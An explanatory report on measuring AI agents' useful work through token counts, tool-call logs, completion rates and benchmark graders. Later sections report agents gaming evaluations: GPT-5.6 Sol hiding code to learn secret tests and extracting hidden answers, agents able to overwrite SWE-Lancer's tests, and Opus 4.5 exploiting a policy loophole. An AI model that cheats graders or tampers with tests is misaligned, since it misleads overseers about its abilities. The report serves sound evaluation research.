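The small model wrote 4.4 times as many tokens as the larger model and got fewer than a third as many answers right. Both models faced the same questions, so different questions cannot explain the gap, though each question was presumably harder for the small model.

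The size of the gap may not be typical, because Du and colleagues chose questions on which the models' responses differed greatly in length. They also made the models always pick the most probable next token, where the system allowed it. Berdoz and colleagues note that settings like this can cause reasoning models to get stuck in repetitive loops. Such loops could account for some of the small model's 116,200 tokens.

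Du and colleagues use this pair to argue that a wordy small model can become expensive to run. At the prices they list, however, the small model was cheaper in total and slightly cheaper per correct answer. Their other example is DeepSeek-v4-pro, which cost $12.60 to test, compared with $9.50 for GPT-5.4 at similar accuracy. But the GPT-5.4 token counts look odd because they average 4,646 per mathematics problem at low effort and 659 at high effort. If the counts omit some of the reasoning, the $9.50 cost is too low as well.

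### How difficulty can reverse the result

Mixing easy and hard questions can make extra tokens look harmful even when they help. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and usually gives longer answers to the hard ones. Its longer answers may be wrong more often because the questions are harder, even if the extra tokens improve its accuracy.

| Questions | Short answers correct | Long answers correct |
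|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All | 78 of 100 (78%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

Long answers are more accurate than short ones on both easy and hard questions, yet 27 points less accurate overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because 80 of the 100 long answers are to hard questions, compared with 20 of the 100 short ones. With an equal mix of easy and hard questions, short answers would score 60% and long ones 67.5%.

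An evaluator who saw only the bottom row might cap the length of answers and make the model worse. A developer who sees that longer answers do better within each band might make the opposite mistake and force the model to write more, when the long answers may have been better because the model found a promising approach and followed it through. Sorting by difficulty removes one source of confusion, but finding out what extra tokens do requires running the same questions again with a different token limit or effort setting. The GPT-5.5 results come from this kind of test, and more effort helped.

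### Separating unfinished answers from wrong ones

Even with difficulty under control, a low number of correct answers per token can have several causes. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, separate three of them. A model may run out of tokens before it answers, it may finish with a wrong answer, or it may answer correctly but at great length. Their formula combines the three:

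correct answers per 1,000 tokens = 1,000 × share finished × share of finished answers that are correct ÷ average tokens per question

An answer counts as finished if the model stops by itself within its token budget, the most tokens it may use on a question, whether or not the answer is correct. Multiplying the share of answers that finish by the share of finished answers that are correct gives the overall accuracy, because an unfinished answer cannot count as correct. Evaluators can use the formula on models whose reasoning they cannot see, because it requires only the number of tokens, whether each answer was correct and whether the model ran out of budget.

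Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and average 10,000 tokens per question.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 95 | 60 |
| Finished and correct | 57 (60% of 95) | 57 (95% of 60) |
| Finished but wrong | 38 | 3 |
| Ran out of tokens | 5 | 40 |
| Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Both models have 57% accuracy and the same number of correct answers per token, but they need different remedies. Model A usually finishes and is often wrong, so a larger budget would do little. If it got 60% of its five unfinished questions right, its accuracy would rise to 60%. Model B is nearly always right when it finishes. If it got 95% of its 40 unfinished questions right, its accuracy would rise to 95%. That estimate is probably too high, since the questions that used up the budget are likely to be the hardest. Running those 40 questions again with a larger budget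 would show how much Model B improves.

A larger budget would not help if Model B is repeating itself. Where the reasoning is visible, Kaiser and colleagues check for repetition by applying file compression to the text, because repetitive text shrinks more. This detects repeated wording but does not show whether the reasoning is correct.

One study tested 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of puzzles in which a model has to follow a series of changes to several people and answer a question about one of them. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 76% and 75%, but o4-mini averaged 6,232 tokens and Gemini 14,416, so o4-mini got about 2.3 times as many answers right per token. Gemini's main weakness was that it often ran out of its token budget, though it was usually right when it finished. Many other models finished most of their answers but got more of them wrong.

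This result depends on the limit the researchers chose, 32,768 tokens for the question and answer together. Gemini might have finished more often with a higher limit. But the limit does not explain all the long failures. Among answers that finished, the wrong ones were on average 1.23 times as long as the correct ones. This difference could again be due to overthinking or to harder questions.

An evaluator who knows roughly how much work each question needs can break the average length down further. For CogniLoad, Kaiser and colleagues counted the conditions a solver has to check and the changes it has to make for the person the puzzle asks about. Models wrote between 13.7 and 127 tokens per unit of this work, a ninefold difference. This ratio makes long and short puzzles easier to compare within one test, but a step in a logic puzzle is not the same unit as a step in an arithmetic problem.

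### Reporting token counts

The most useful single figure is tokens per correct answer, which is the total number of tokens, including those used on failed attempts, divided by the number of correct answers. Averaging the rates for individual questions gives too much weight to short correct answers. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 100 tokens and another wrongly in 9,900. Overall, it produces one correct answer per 10,000 tokens, or 0.1 per 1,000. The rates for the two questions are 10 and 0 correct answers per 1,000 tokens, and their average is 5, which is 50 times too high.

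Reports of tokens per correct answer should include accuracy. GPT-5.5 used the fewest tokens per correct answer with reasoning turned off, when it got three-quarters of the questions wrong. Combining accuracy and length into one score still requires someone to decide how many tokens a correct answer is worth. Du and colleagues subtract a length penalty from accuracy, which puts GPT-5.5 at medium effort ahead of extra high, 82.2 to 81.6. Halving the penalty would put extra high ahead, 85.8 to 84.1.

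Evaluators should also report accuracy and tokens separately for easy, medium and hard questions. They can set these bands by the size of the problem or by how often a fixed group of other models solves it. Answer length is a poor basis for the bands, because it would put easy questions with rambling answers in the hard band. If two models have different averages but similar results within each band, the difference probably comes from the mix of questions.

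Finally, evaluators should test each model at several token budgets and report the share of answers it finishes within each. As Tomlinson and colleagues' results show, a single budget may be generous for small problems but too tight for large ones. In a safety test, it could make a capable model look harmless. With several budgets, evaluators can also calculate how many extra tokens each additional correct answer takes. For GPT-5.5, this was about 2,700 when going from no reasoning to low effort, and about 214,000 when going from medium to extra high. Whether the extra tokens are worthwhile depends on their price, how long the user can wait and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

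## Interpreting the number of tool calls

An agent can make dozens of tool calls that give it no new information, so a high count doesn't show that it did useful work. Tool calls can still look like better evidence of work than tokens, because they reach something outside the model, such as a search engine or a customer database.

### What a log of calls records

Suppose a shop's agent receives a customer's request for a refund on some headphones. The program that runs the agent gives the model this message and a list of tools. The model replies with a request that names a tool and its arguments. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model reads everything so far before it makes another request or writes its final answer. One run might go like this:

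| Call | Request | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the customer by email address | Customer 812 | New information |
| 2 | List customer 812's orders | Three orders | New information |
| 3 | Open order 3 | Headphones, £40, delivered 2 June | New information |
| 4 | Open order 3 | Same as call 3 | None |
| 5 | Refund £40 on order 3 | Accepted | Changes the database |

A log of tool calls usually contains the requests and results, but an evaluator has to work out the effects of each call. The log doesn't show whether the agent used a result, or whether it should have looked up something it never requested.

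A call with an effect isn't necessarily useful. A refund to the wrong customer changes the database, and a search can bring new information that has nothing to do with the task. Still, sorting calls by effect is much better than counting them. Take two agents that work on the same task:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 40 | 15 |
| Calls that added nothing | 28 | 2 |
| Productive calls | 12 | 13 |
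| Productive share | 30% | 87% |

Agent A looks more diligent, but it made one fewer productive call than agent B.

The 28 wasted calls also add computation to later steps, because the model rereads every earlier result at each step. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, calculations and file reading. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 8.26 calls per question, writing about 1,900 tokens and reading about 104,000. After being trained to make fewer calls, it averaged 3.42 calls (59% fewer) and read about 35,000 tokens (67% fewer).

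### A progress test for repeated calls

A repeated call is idle if neither the environment nor the agent's information has changed since the agent last made it. Call 4 in the refund log is idle. If the agent had opened order 3 again after the refund, that call would not have been idle, because the order had changed.

Tool calls can be analyzed by analogy with the spin detector of Li and colleagues, which checks whether a thread has returned to the same state without making any change visible to other processors. The environment corresponds to shared memory, and the agent's information to the registers. The detector's circuit could check every register and store, but an evaluator sees only what the tools return and has to approximate the check.

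*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a call as a loop if the agent has already made the same call with the same arguments and received an identical result. The paper notes that OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, uses a stricter rule and flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, instead compare both the action and the observed state, such as the agent's location and what it is carrying. In one of their household simulations, the agent had to put a cool tomato in a microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. Opening and closing both change the environment, but each round returns it to the same state. The OpenHands rule would miss this loop because no action occurs twice in a row.

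The analogy with spinning fails in several cases. An agent that starts a 20-minute software build may check once a minute whether it has finished. The first 19 checks return "running", and a rule that compares consecutive results would count 18 of them as idle. But the build is progressing, and checking may be the agent's only way to find out when it ends. Evaluators should count such calls separately, as waiting. A repeated web search is also legitimate if it returns new pages.

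A repeated call can also change something even when it returns the same result. If the agent sends the £40 refund twice and both replies are "accepted", the rule in *DeLoop* would classify the second call as a loop, although the customer may now have £80.

An agent may also repeat a call because it has lost information. When a run grows too long for the model to read, the program may replace the earlier steps with a summary. Chen and colleagues sampled the model's next action at 300 points in such runs, with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. A repeat that recovers a lost result isn't idle by the progress test, and the remedy is to give the agent better memory. Yet in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that it could still read word for word.

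Matching calls by tool name alone flags far too many as duplicates. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email, notes that several calls to one tool may fetch successive pages of results or look up different people. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), which classifies defects in coding agents' runs, likewise treats weak progress, rather than repetition alone, as the main sign of a duplicate step.

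### Repeated calls in failed runs

Runs with loops fail more often than runs without them. Chen and colleagues tested six models on CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through a series of calls. With summaries, the models failed an average of 59.5% of runs that contained a loop and 33.4% of runs that didn't. The gap was widest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed 48% of runs with a loop and 12% of those without.

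Difficulty could explain some of this gap, as it could with long answers. A better test is to remove the loops and see whether success rises. The researchers trained models on pairs of actions from their own runs. In each pair, the bad example was a repeated call and the good example was the first later action that broke the loop.

| Model | Runs with a loop | Steps per task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
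| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 15.0 → 4.7 | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 13.5 → 8.8 | 37.7% → 44.8% |

Training removed nearly all of the smallest model's loops and two-thirds of its steps, but the model solved hardly any more tasks, so its loops had mostly wasted steps and seldom caused its failures. It also learned to stop sooner. At 250 points where the untrained model had looped, the share of next actions that ended the task rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. The larger models' success rates, by contrast, rose by about 7 points.

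Yu and colleagues interrupted loops during the run of an agent that used Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of allowed actions without writing out its reasoning. When Jev was about to repeat an action for the third time in the same state, the program substituted Jev's next-best choice. Success rose from 78% to 89% on household tasks, from 39% to 62% on map reading and from 54% to 66% on cooking. When a larger language model took over for up to two actions instead, success on the same tasks averaged 99%, 99% and 84% across seven such models. Breaking the loop therefore improved success, and more so when the replacement actions were better. The cooking tasks include actions that the agent can't undo, which limits how much a late intervention can help.

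Repetition doesn't always mean failure, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in just over half of its CodeGym runs that contained a loop. MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, includes step repetition. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applies MAST to agents that diagnose faults in computer services, and lists repeated tool calls among their frequent failures. But in this kind of work, an agent may not see that a fact matters until it has found other evidence, so going back to an earlier source can be sensible.

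The number of tool calls also depends on the program around the model. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was tested on two sets of tasks. It repeated an identical call in 30–45% of tasks when it chose one step at a time, but in only 1.9% and 5.9% when it planned all its steps first. When the search tool returned only its top result, the step-by-step agent repeated a call in 66.9% of tasks on one test. Across the models and tests in the study, the two approaches had similar accuracy in most settings.

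A tool call can be unhelpful even if it doesn't repeat an earlier one. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by coding agents for calls based on wrong assumptions about the environment. Such calls appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones.

### Calls the agent did not need

To find out how many calls an agent could have done without, Ye and colleagues had a language model judge every call in 221 GAIA runs. A call was removable if the agent could have dropped it, or merged it with a neighbouring call, without losing the evidence for its answer. By this standard, 68% of the calls were removable, and 183 of the runs contained at least one. The judge found three kinds of waste in those 183 runs, often more than one kind in the same run:

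- **No relevant new information**, as in aimless searches or further checks of a settled fact. This occurred in 91% of the runs, and 42% of those had wrong answers.
- **Near-exact repeats**, in 63% of the runs, of which 68% had wrong answers.
- **Side searches after a missed lead**, in 42% of the runs, of which 74% had wrong answers.

The most common kind of waste was the least closely associated with failure. In one run, only 5 of 20 calls advanced the task. Six searches returned a link to the table the agent needed, but the agent never opened the link and reached the 20-call limit without answering.

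The 68% probably overstates avoidable waste. The judge reviewed the runs after they had finished, and a search that turned out not to help may still have been reasonable to try.

An agent may also call a tool when it needs none. *SMART* (2025) defines tool overuse as relying on a tool for something the model could have done from its own knowledge, and reports cases where using the tool turned a right answer into a wrong one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Prompts that discouraged tool calls also reduced them on hard tasks, where the models needed them.

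*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that penalizing every tool call equally during training may suppress useful exploration on hard questions. Ye and colleagues instead estimated in advance how many calls each training task required and rewarded correct answers more when the agent stayed below that number. Users can also choose between a low-effort and a high-effort setting. The table gives results on GAIA.

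| Model | Before training | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

For the 9B model at low effort, over half of the reduction came from runs that had previously used all 20 calls, and nearly all of those runs had failed. But the judge classed 21% of the removed calls as necessary. The 9B model became less accurate on four sets of shorter questions, where there was less waste to remove. At low effort, its score on one set fell from 75.8% to 63.2%.

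### Whether a larger budget helps

A call budget is the maximum number of tool calls an agent may make on a task. Raising it helps if agents are running out of calls, but may do little otherwise. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests Gemini 2.5 Pro with one tool for searching the web and another for opening pages. The budget applies to each tool separately. The table shows the model's results on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

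| Budget per tool | Searches per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% |
| 10, with the remaining budget shown | 8.5 | 12.8% |

Raising the tool-call budget from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question. The agent often stopped because it judged its answer good enough or considered itself stuck. Telling it after each call how much budget remained worked about as well as giving it ten times the budget. These reminders raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points across all nine combinations of three models and three test sets. Repeated runs often varied by about a point, so the consistent improvement is more convincing than any single gain.

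*Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes an agent whose accuracy was limited by its budget of tool calls. With a budget of 10 calls, the agent ran out on 62 of 148 questions in one set and 118 of 258 in another. With 30, it ran out on 3 and 11. Accuracy rose sharply up to 30 calls and then levelled off. With an ample budget, the agent averaged only about 11 and 13 turns on the two sets, so a budget set near the average would have cut off many of the longer searches.

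### When few calls are a bad sign

A low count may mean that an agent is skilled, that it gave up, or that it skipped a check. On one GAIA question, Ye and colleagues' untrained 27B model made 15 calls. It had found the right page by the second call, but then repeated the same search several times and ran three scripts to find one field. The trained model made 3 calls at low effort and 7 at high effort, using the extra four for checking. All three answers were correct, so the checks made no difference here, though they might catch an error on another question.

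A model that has given up on calling tools can also look efficient. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% when it had to reason before acting. The model described the calls it would make but hardly ever produced a valid one. During training, a competing method that Ye and colleagues tested reduced the 27B model to 0.01 calls per run.

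A skipped check is harder to detect, because the result may still be right. The shop's agent could refund £40 on the customer's word without opening the order. If the headphones did cost £40, the database would look the same as if the agent had checked. Evaluators can catch this by listing the facts an agent has to look up to do the task properly and checking whether each one appears in a tool result. Ye and colleagues used such checklists in training, with two or three facts per task. A run without tool calls covers none of the facts on the list, even if the agent guesses the right answer.

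### How tool design changes the count

The same work can take one call or many. An agent that has to read 200 orders needs 10 calls if the tool returns 20 at a time and 2 if it returns 100. If the agent can run its own code, it might fetch all 200 in a single call. Agents also sometimes make more calls than they need. *MEMTRACK* (2025), a test of agents that work across several office platforms, found them asking for 50 messages from a channel and then for 100 from the same channel.

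Tools can also overlap. *CostBench* (2025) describes a travel agent that called one tool to settle a preference, then another that both settled it and ran the search, so the first call was unnecessary. Comparing two agents' call counts is therefore fair only when they have the same tools and the same limits on what one call can return.

### What to log for each call

An evaluator needs the following details to interpret the number of calls:

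- **Request:** the tool, its arguments and the time. The log should include calls that the program blocked. When Chen and colleagues blocked exact repeats, the agent still proposed them in 71% of tasks, about as often as before.
- **Result:** the full result, or a fingerprint of it that shows whether two results are identical. Errors should come from the tool's status code, because a retrieved email may contain the word "failed".
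- **Change to the environment:** which records the call created, altered or deleted.
- **Earlier calls:** whether the agent had made the same call before and could still read the result.
- **Waiting:** whether the call was checking on a job that was still running.
- **Size:** how many pages, records or separate operations the call covered.
- **End of the run:** whether the agent answered, stopped without an answer or ran out of calls.

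Software can use these details to flag repeated calls, but the number flagged is only a minimum for the number wasted. Ye and colleagues applied a rule for near-identical calls to 7,964 calls by the 9B model before and after training. The rule flagged 1,307 (16%), and their judge considered almost all of these removable. But the judge also considered 61% of the untrained model's calls removable, and most of those were too different from earlier calls for the rule to catch. To estimate the rest, someone has to read a sample of runs and decide what each call contributed.

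## Checking what a task-completion rate counts

A task-completion rate is usually a better guide to useful work than a count of tokens or tool calls, because a grader checks the result of each run. But "completed" can mean that the run ended, that the agent submitted an answer, or that the answer was right. Graders also pass some wrong results and fail some right ones.

### Three meanings of completion

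Suppose 100 customers ask a shop's agent for a refund. All 100 runs end, because the program stops any run that exceeds a time limit. In 80 of them, the agent says it has dealt with the request, and in 60 of those, the right customer receives the right amount. A report could give the completion rate as 100%, 80% or 60%. It could also give 75%, by dividing the 60 correct refunds by the 80 runs in which the agent said it had dealt with the request.

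Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues use the second meaning in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026). They gave agents four scientific tasks and access to specialist models that other researchers had published. A run counted as complete if the agent submitted an answer within its time limit of 5, 10 or 20 minutes. Of the 8,640 runs, 80.7% were complete and 19.3% ran out of time.

The researchers then scored the submitted answers and checked whether each score beat a trivial answer's score by a set margin (labelled "clearing the bar" in the table). On multiple-choice questions, for example, guessing scores 25%, and an agent had to score more than 30%. The third column is the product of the first two.

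| Task | Runs that submitted an answer | Submitted answers that cleared the bar | All runs that cleared the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating redshift from galaxy images | 76.3% | 46.2% | 35% |
| Astronomy questions | 95.3% | 95.3% | 91% |
| Classifying DNA sequences | 89.3% | 99.5% | 89% |
| Predicting how RNA folds | 61.7% | 91.3% | 56% |
| All four tasks | 80.7% | 84% | 68% |

The choice of denominator changes which task looks harder. Agents submitted answers more often on the redshift task than on RNA folding, but a much larger share of all RNA runs passed. The 91.3% for RNA folding is less impressive than it looks because it excludes more than a third of the runs.

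An answer can meet the standard for completion without being good. On the astronomy questions, the agents' submitted answers averaged 68.5% correct. The language model behind the agents scored 96.7% when it answered the questions directly, but nearly every agent sent them to a weaker specialist model.

A completion rate in this sense can rise while the work gets worse. For the small and medium-sized language models, a longer time limit raised the completion rate but lowered the average score of the submitted answers. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that the extra time may mainly let an agent continue with a poor approach until it has something to submit. Some of the drop in average score could come from runs that would have timed out under a shorter limit, but the pattern largely held among configurations that completed runs under all three limits.

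Runs that exceed a limit should normally stay in the denominator, because a user in the same position would have waited and received nothing. Evaluators can reasonably drop runs that failed because their server crashed, as long as they report how many. They should also run each task several times. Wiedmann and colleagues ran every configuration five times, and on RNA folding 72% of them finished some runs but not others.

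### How graders work and how they go wrong

Most graders for agents run tests, inspect the final state of a database or other environment, or use a language model to evaluate the answer.

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, uses tests to grade solutions to real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent sees the report and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. It writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, which must pass every test in two sets. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while the second passed before and should still pass.

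Tests accept wrong patches when they check too little. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from a charting library whose curve-fitting function mishandled missing values. The test removed x and y values from the same rows, so the numbers of missing x and y values were always equal. One agent's patch passed even though it raised an error whenever those numbers differed.

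Tests also reject correct patches when they check for details that the agent could not have known. In one SWE-bench problem, the original programmer wrote a function called get_annotation, and the tests load it by name. The bug report never mentions that name, so a patch that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails.

A grader can also compare the final state, such as an airline's database, with the state that a correct run would produce. This method can pass an agent that also took harmful actions. Zhu and colleagues note that OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, checks only the parts of the state that concern the task, so it could miss such actions. The final state also doesn't reveal corrupt success, in which an agent gets the right result by breaking its rules.

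State checks can also mark correct work as failed. Some of OSWorld's checks look for particular elements of live web pages, and the sites have changed since the benchmark was built. This broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section and made one agent's score there 28 percentage points too low.

It isn't always clear whether a failure is the grader's mistake. Anthropic says its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, and that this solution served the customer better. A passage from the company's model card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*, explains that the grader expected the agent to refuse requests to change the booking. The airline might well have wanted that too. When the instructions said the policy was meant to rule out every way of making a change, the model stopped using the loophole.

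Language models can judge answers that have no fixed form, but they may miss plain errors. One task in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, is to find how long it takes to walk from one university to another and then drive to the airport. The right answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53, and the judging model accepted it. A judge could also reject a correct answer because of its wording or because the reference answer is incomplete. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing how well a judge agrees with people, and with itself on repeated attempts, before using it.

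### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove faulty tests from SWE-bench by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best models' scores were rising only slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems.

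Its auditors took the 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

- 35.5% had tests that demanded a particular way of writing the solution, as with get_annotation.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the problem description did not mention. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics function, while the tests covered three.
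- 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems in the audit, which the auditors chose because a model often failed them. The share for the whole benchmark is at least 16.4% (82 of 500), since the audit did not examine the other 362 problems. Choosing problems this way also made the audit much better at finding tests that reject correct patches than tests that accept wrong ones. Models usually pass problems with very lax tests, so such problems would seldom have entered the sample.

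OpenAI also found that some of the problems and solutions were in models' training data. It used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that the parameter came from its training data on a later version of the software. A memorized patch may work, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new bug.

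OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, an automatic filter examined the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two groups reviewed the flagged tasks:

- AI agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This group judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
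- Five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates the share at about 30% and has withdrawn its recommendation. The reviewers saw only flagged tasks, so the count omits flaws the filter missed. Unlike the first audit, this one reported tests that check too little as a separate category. The engineers considered this the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

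Models can pass some of the broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3% on the public set, which is about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the model's passes came from broken tasks. If only 200 are broken, at least 56 did. Lax tests could explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses about unstated requirements could explain others. Removing the broken tasks might therefore raise or lower a model's score.

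OpenAI did both audits, and its models compete on these benchmarks, so it has some interest in blaming failures on the tests. But the evidence about training data counted against OpenAI's model as much as its rivals', and outsiders can easily check the get_annotation example.

### Passing without doing anything

An agent that does nothing can pass more than a third of the tasks in one part of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The correct outcome for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that stops immediately passes without looking up the ticket or replying to the customer.

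Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. An agent that printed the whole database did slightly better than the first, with 40% and 9.6%, because a few tasks only check whether the reply contains certain text. Running the tasks repeatedly would not expose either the first agent or the one that printed the database, since each passes the same tasks every time.

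When an agent that does nothing scores 38%, other agents' scores are easy to misread. Out of 100 such tasks, an agent can pass 38 by leaving the database alone and must do something more to pass the other 62. An agent that passes 60 might have refused all 38 impossible requests and completed 22 of the others, or refused 10 and completed 50. Evaluators could distinguish these cases by reporting the two groups separately, and could also check that the agent looked up the ticket before refusing.

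The do-nothing agent comes from a wider review by Zhu and colleagues, who drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from earlier studies and their own experience. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the flaws they found. Under the checklist, an agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and the grader should pass a run only if the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks broke the first condition, and seven broke the second.

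The worst case was SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, where an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks. The benchmark kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP file, but an agent could list and overwrite the files inside without the password, replacing each test with one that always passes.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Even sound tests may measure something narrower than the result the user wants. A software project's maintainers also care whether a patch is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features working. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

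The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently differ in what they will accept, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests.

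Some of the patches that the grader passed were poorly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. Only the last two kinds are clear grading errors. Whether a working but untidy patch counts as useful work depends on whether the user wants a quick repair or code that other people will have to maintain.

The study probably overstates how often agents would fall short in practice, because the models had a single attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. But other conditions favoured the models. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests and asked them to ignore missing tests in the patches.

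METR found little sign of the opposite error, in which tests reject a good patch. The 31 patches that had failed the tests covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. This result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed and checked whether the tests would reject some correct solution, while METR checked whether the tests had rejected a particular patch that a maintainer would accept. METR's sample of 27 problems is also small enough that the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

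### Time horizons and cheating

Evaluators also have to decide how to count runs that an agent passes by cheating. Suppose that in ten runs an agent passes five honestly, passes three by cheating and fails two. Its score is 50% if the three cheating runs count as failures, 71% if the evaluator drops them, and 80% if they count as passes.

The choice matters even more for measures calculated from pass rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced one of these, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, and not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

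1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The curve falls as tasks get longer.
4. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of around that length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

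In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by this model on its standard agent program than by any other public model it had tested. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

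| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Dropping the runs that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting those runs as successes credits the model for getting past the grader.

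The estimates differ so much partly because the test suite has few long tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. A few runs on those five tasks can therefore shift the curve a lot.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend in AI progress. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

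All three treatments depend on finding the cheating first. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. An evaluator who read only the grader's output would unknowingly count every successful cheat as a pass. The wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats, so reports should include that wording.

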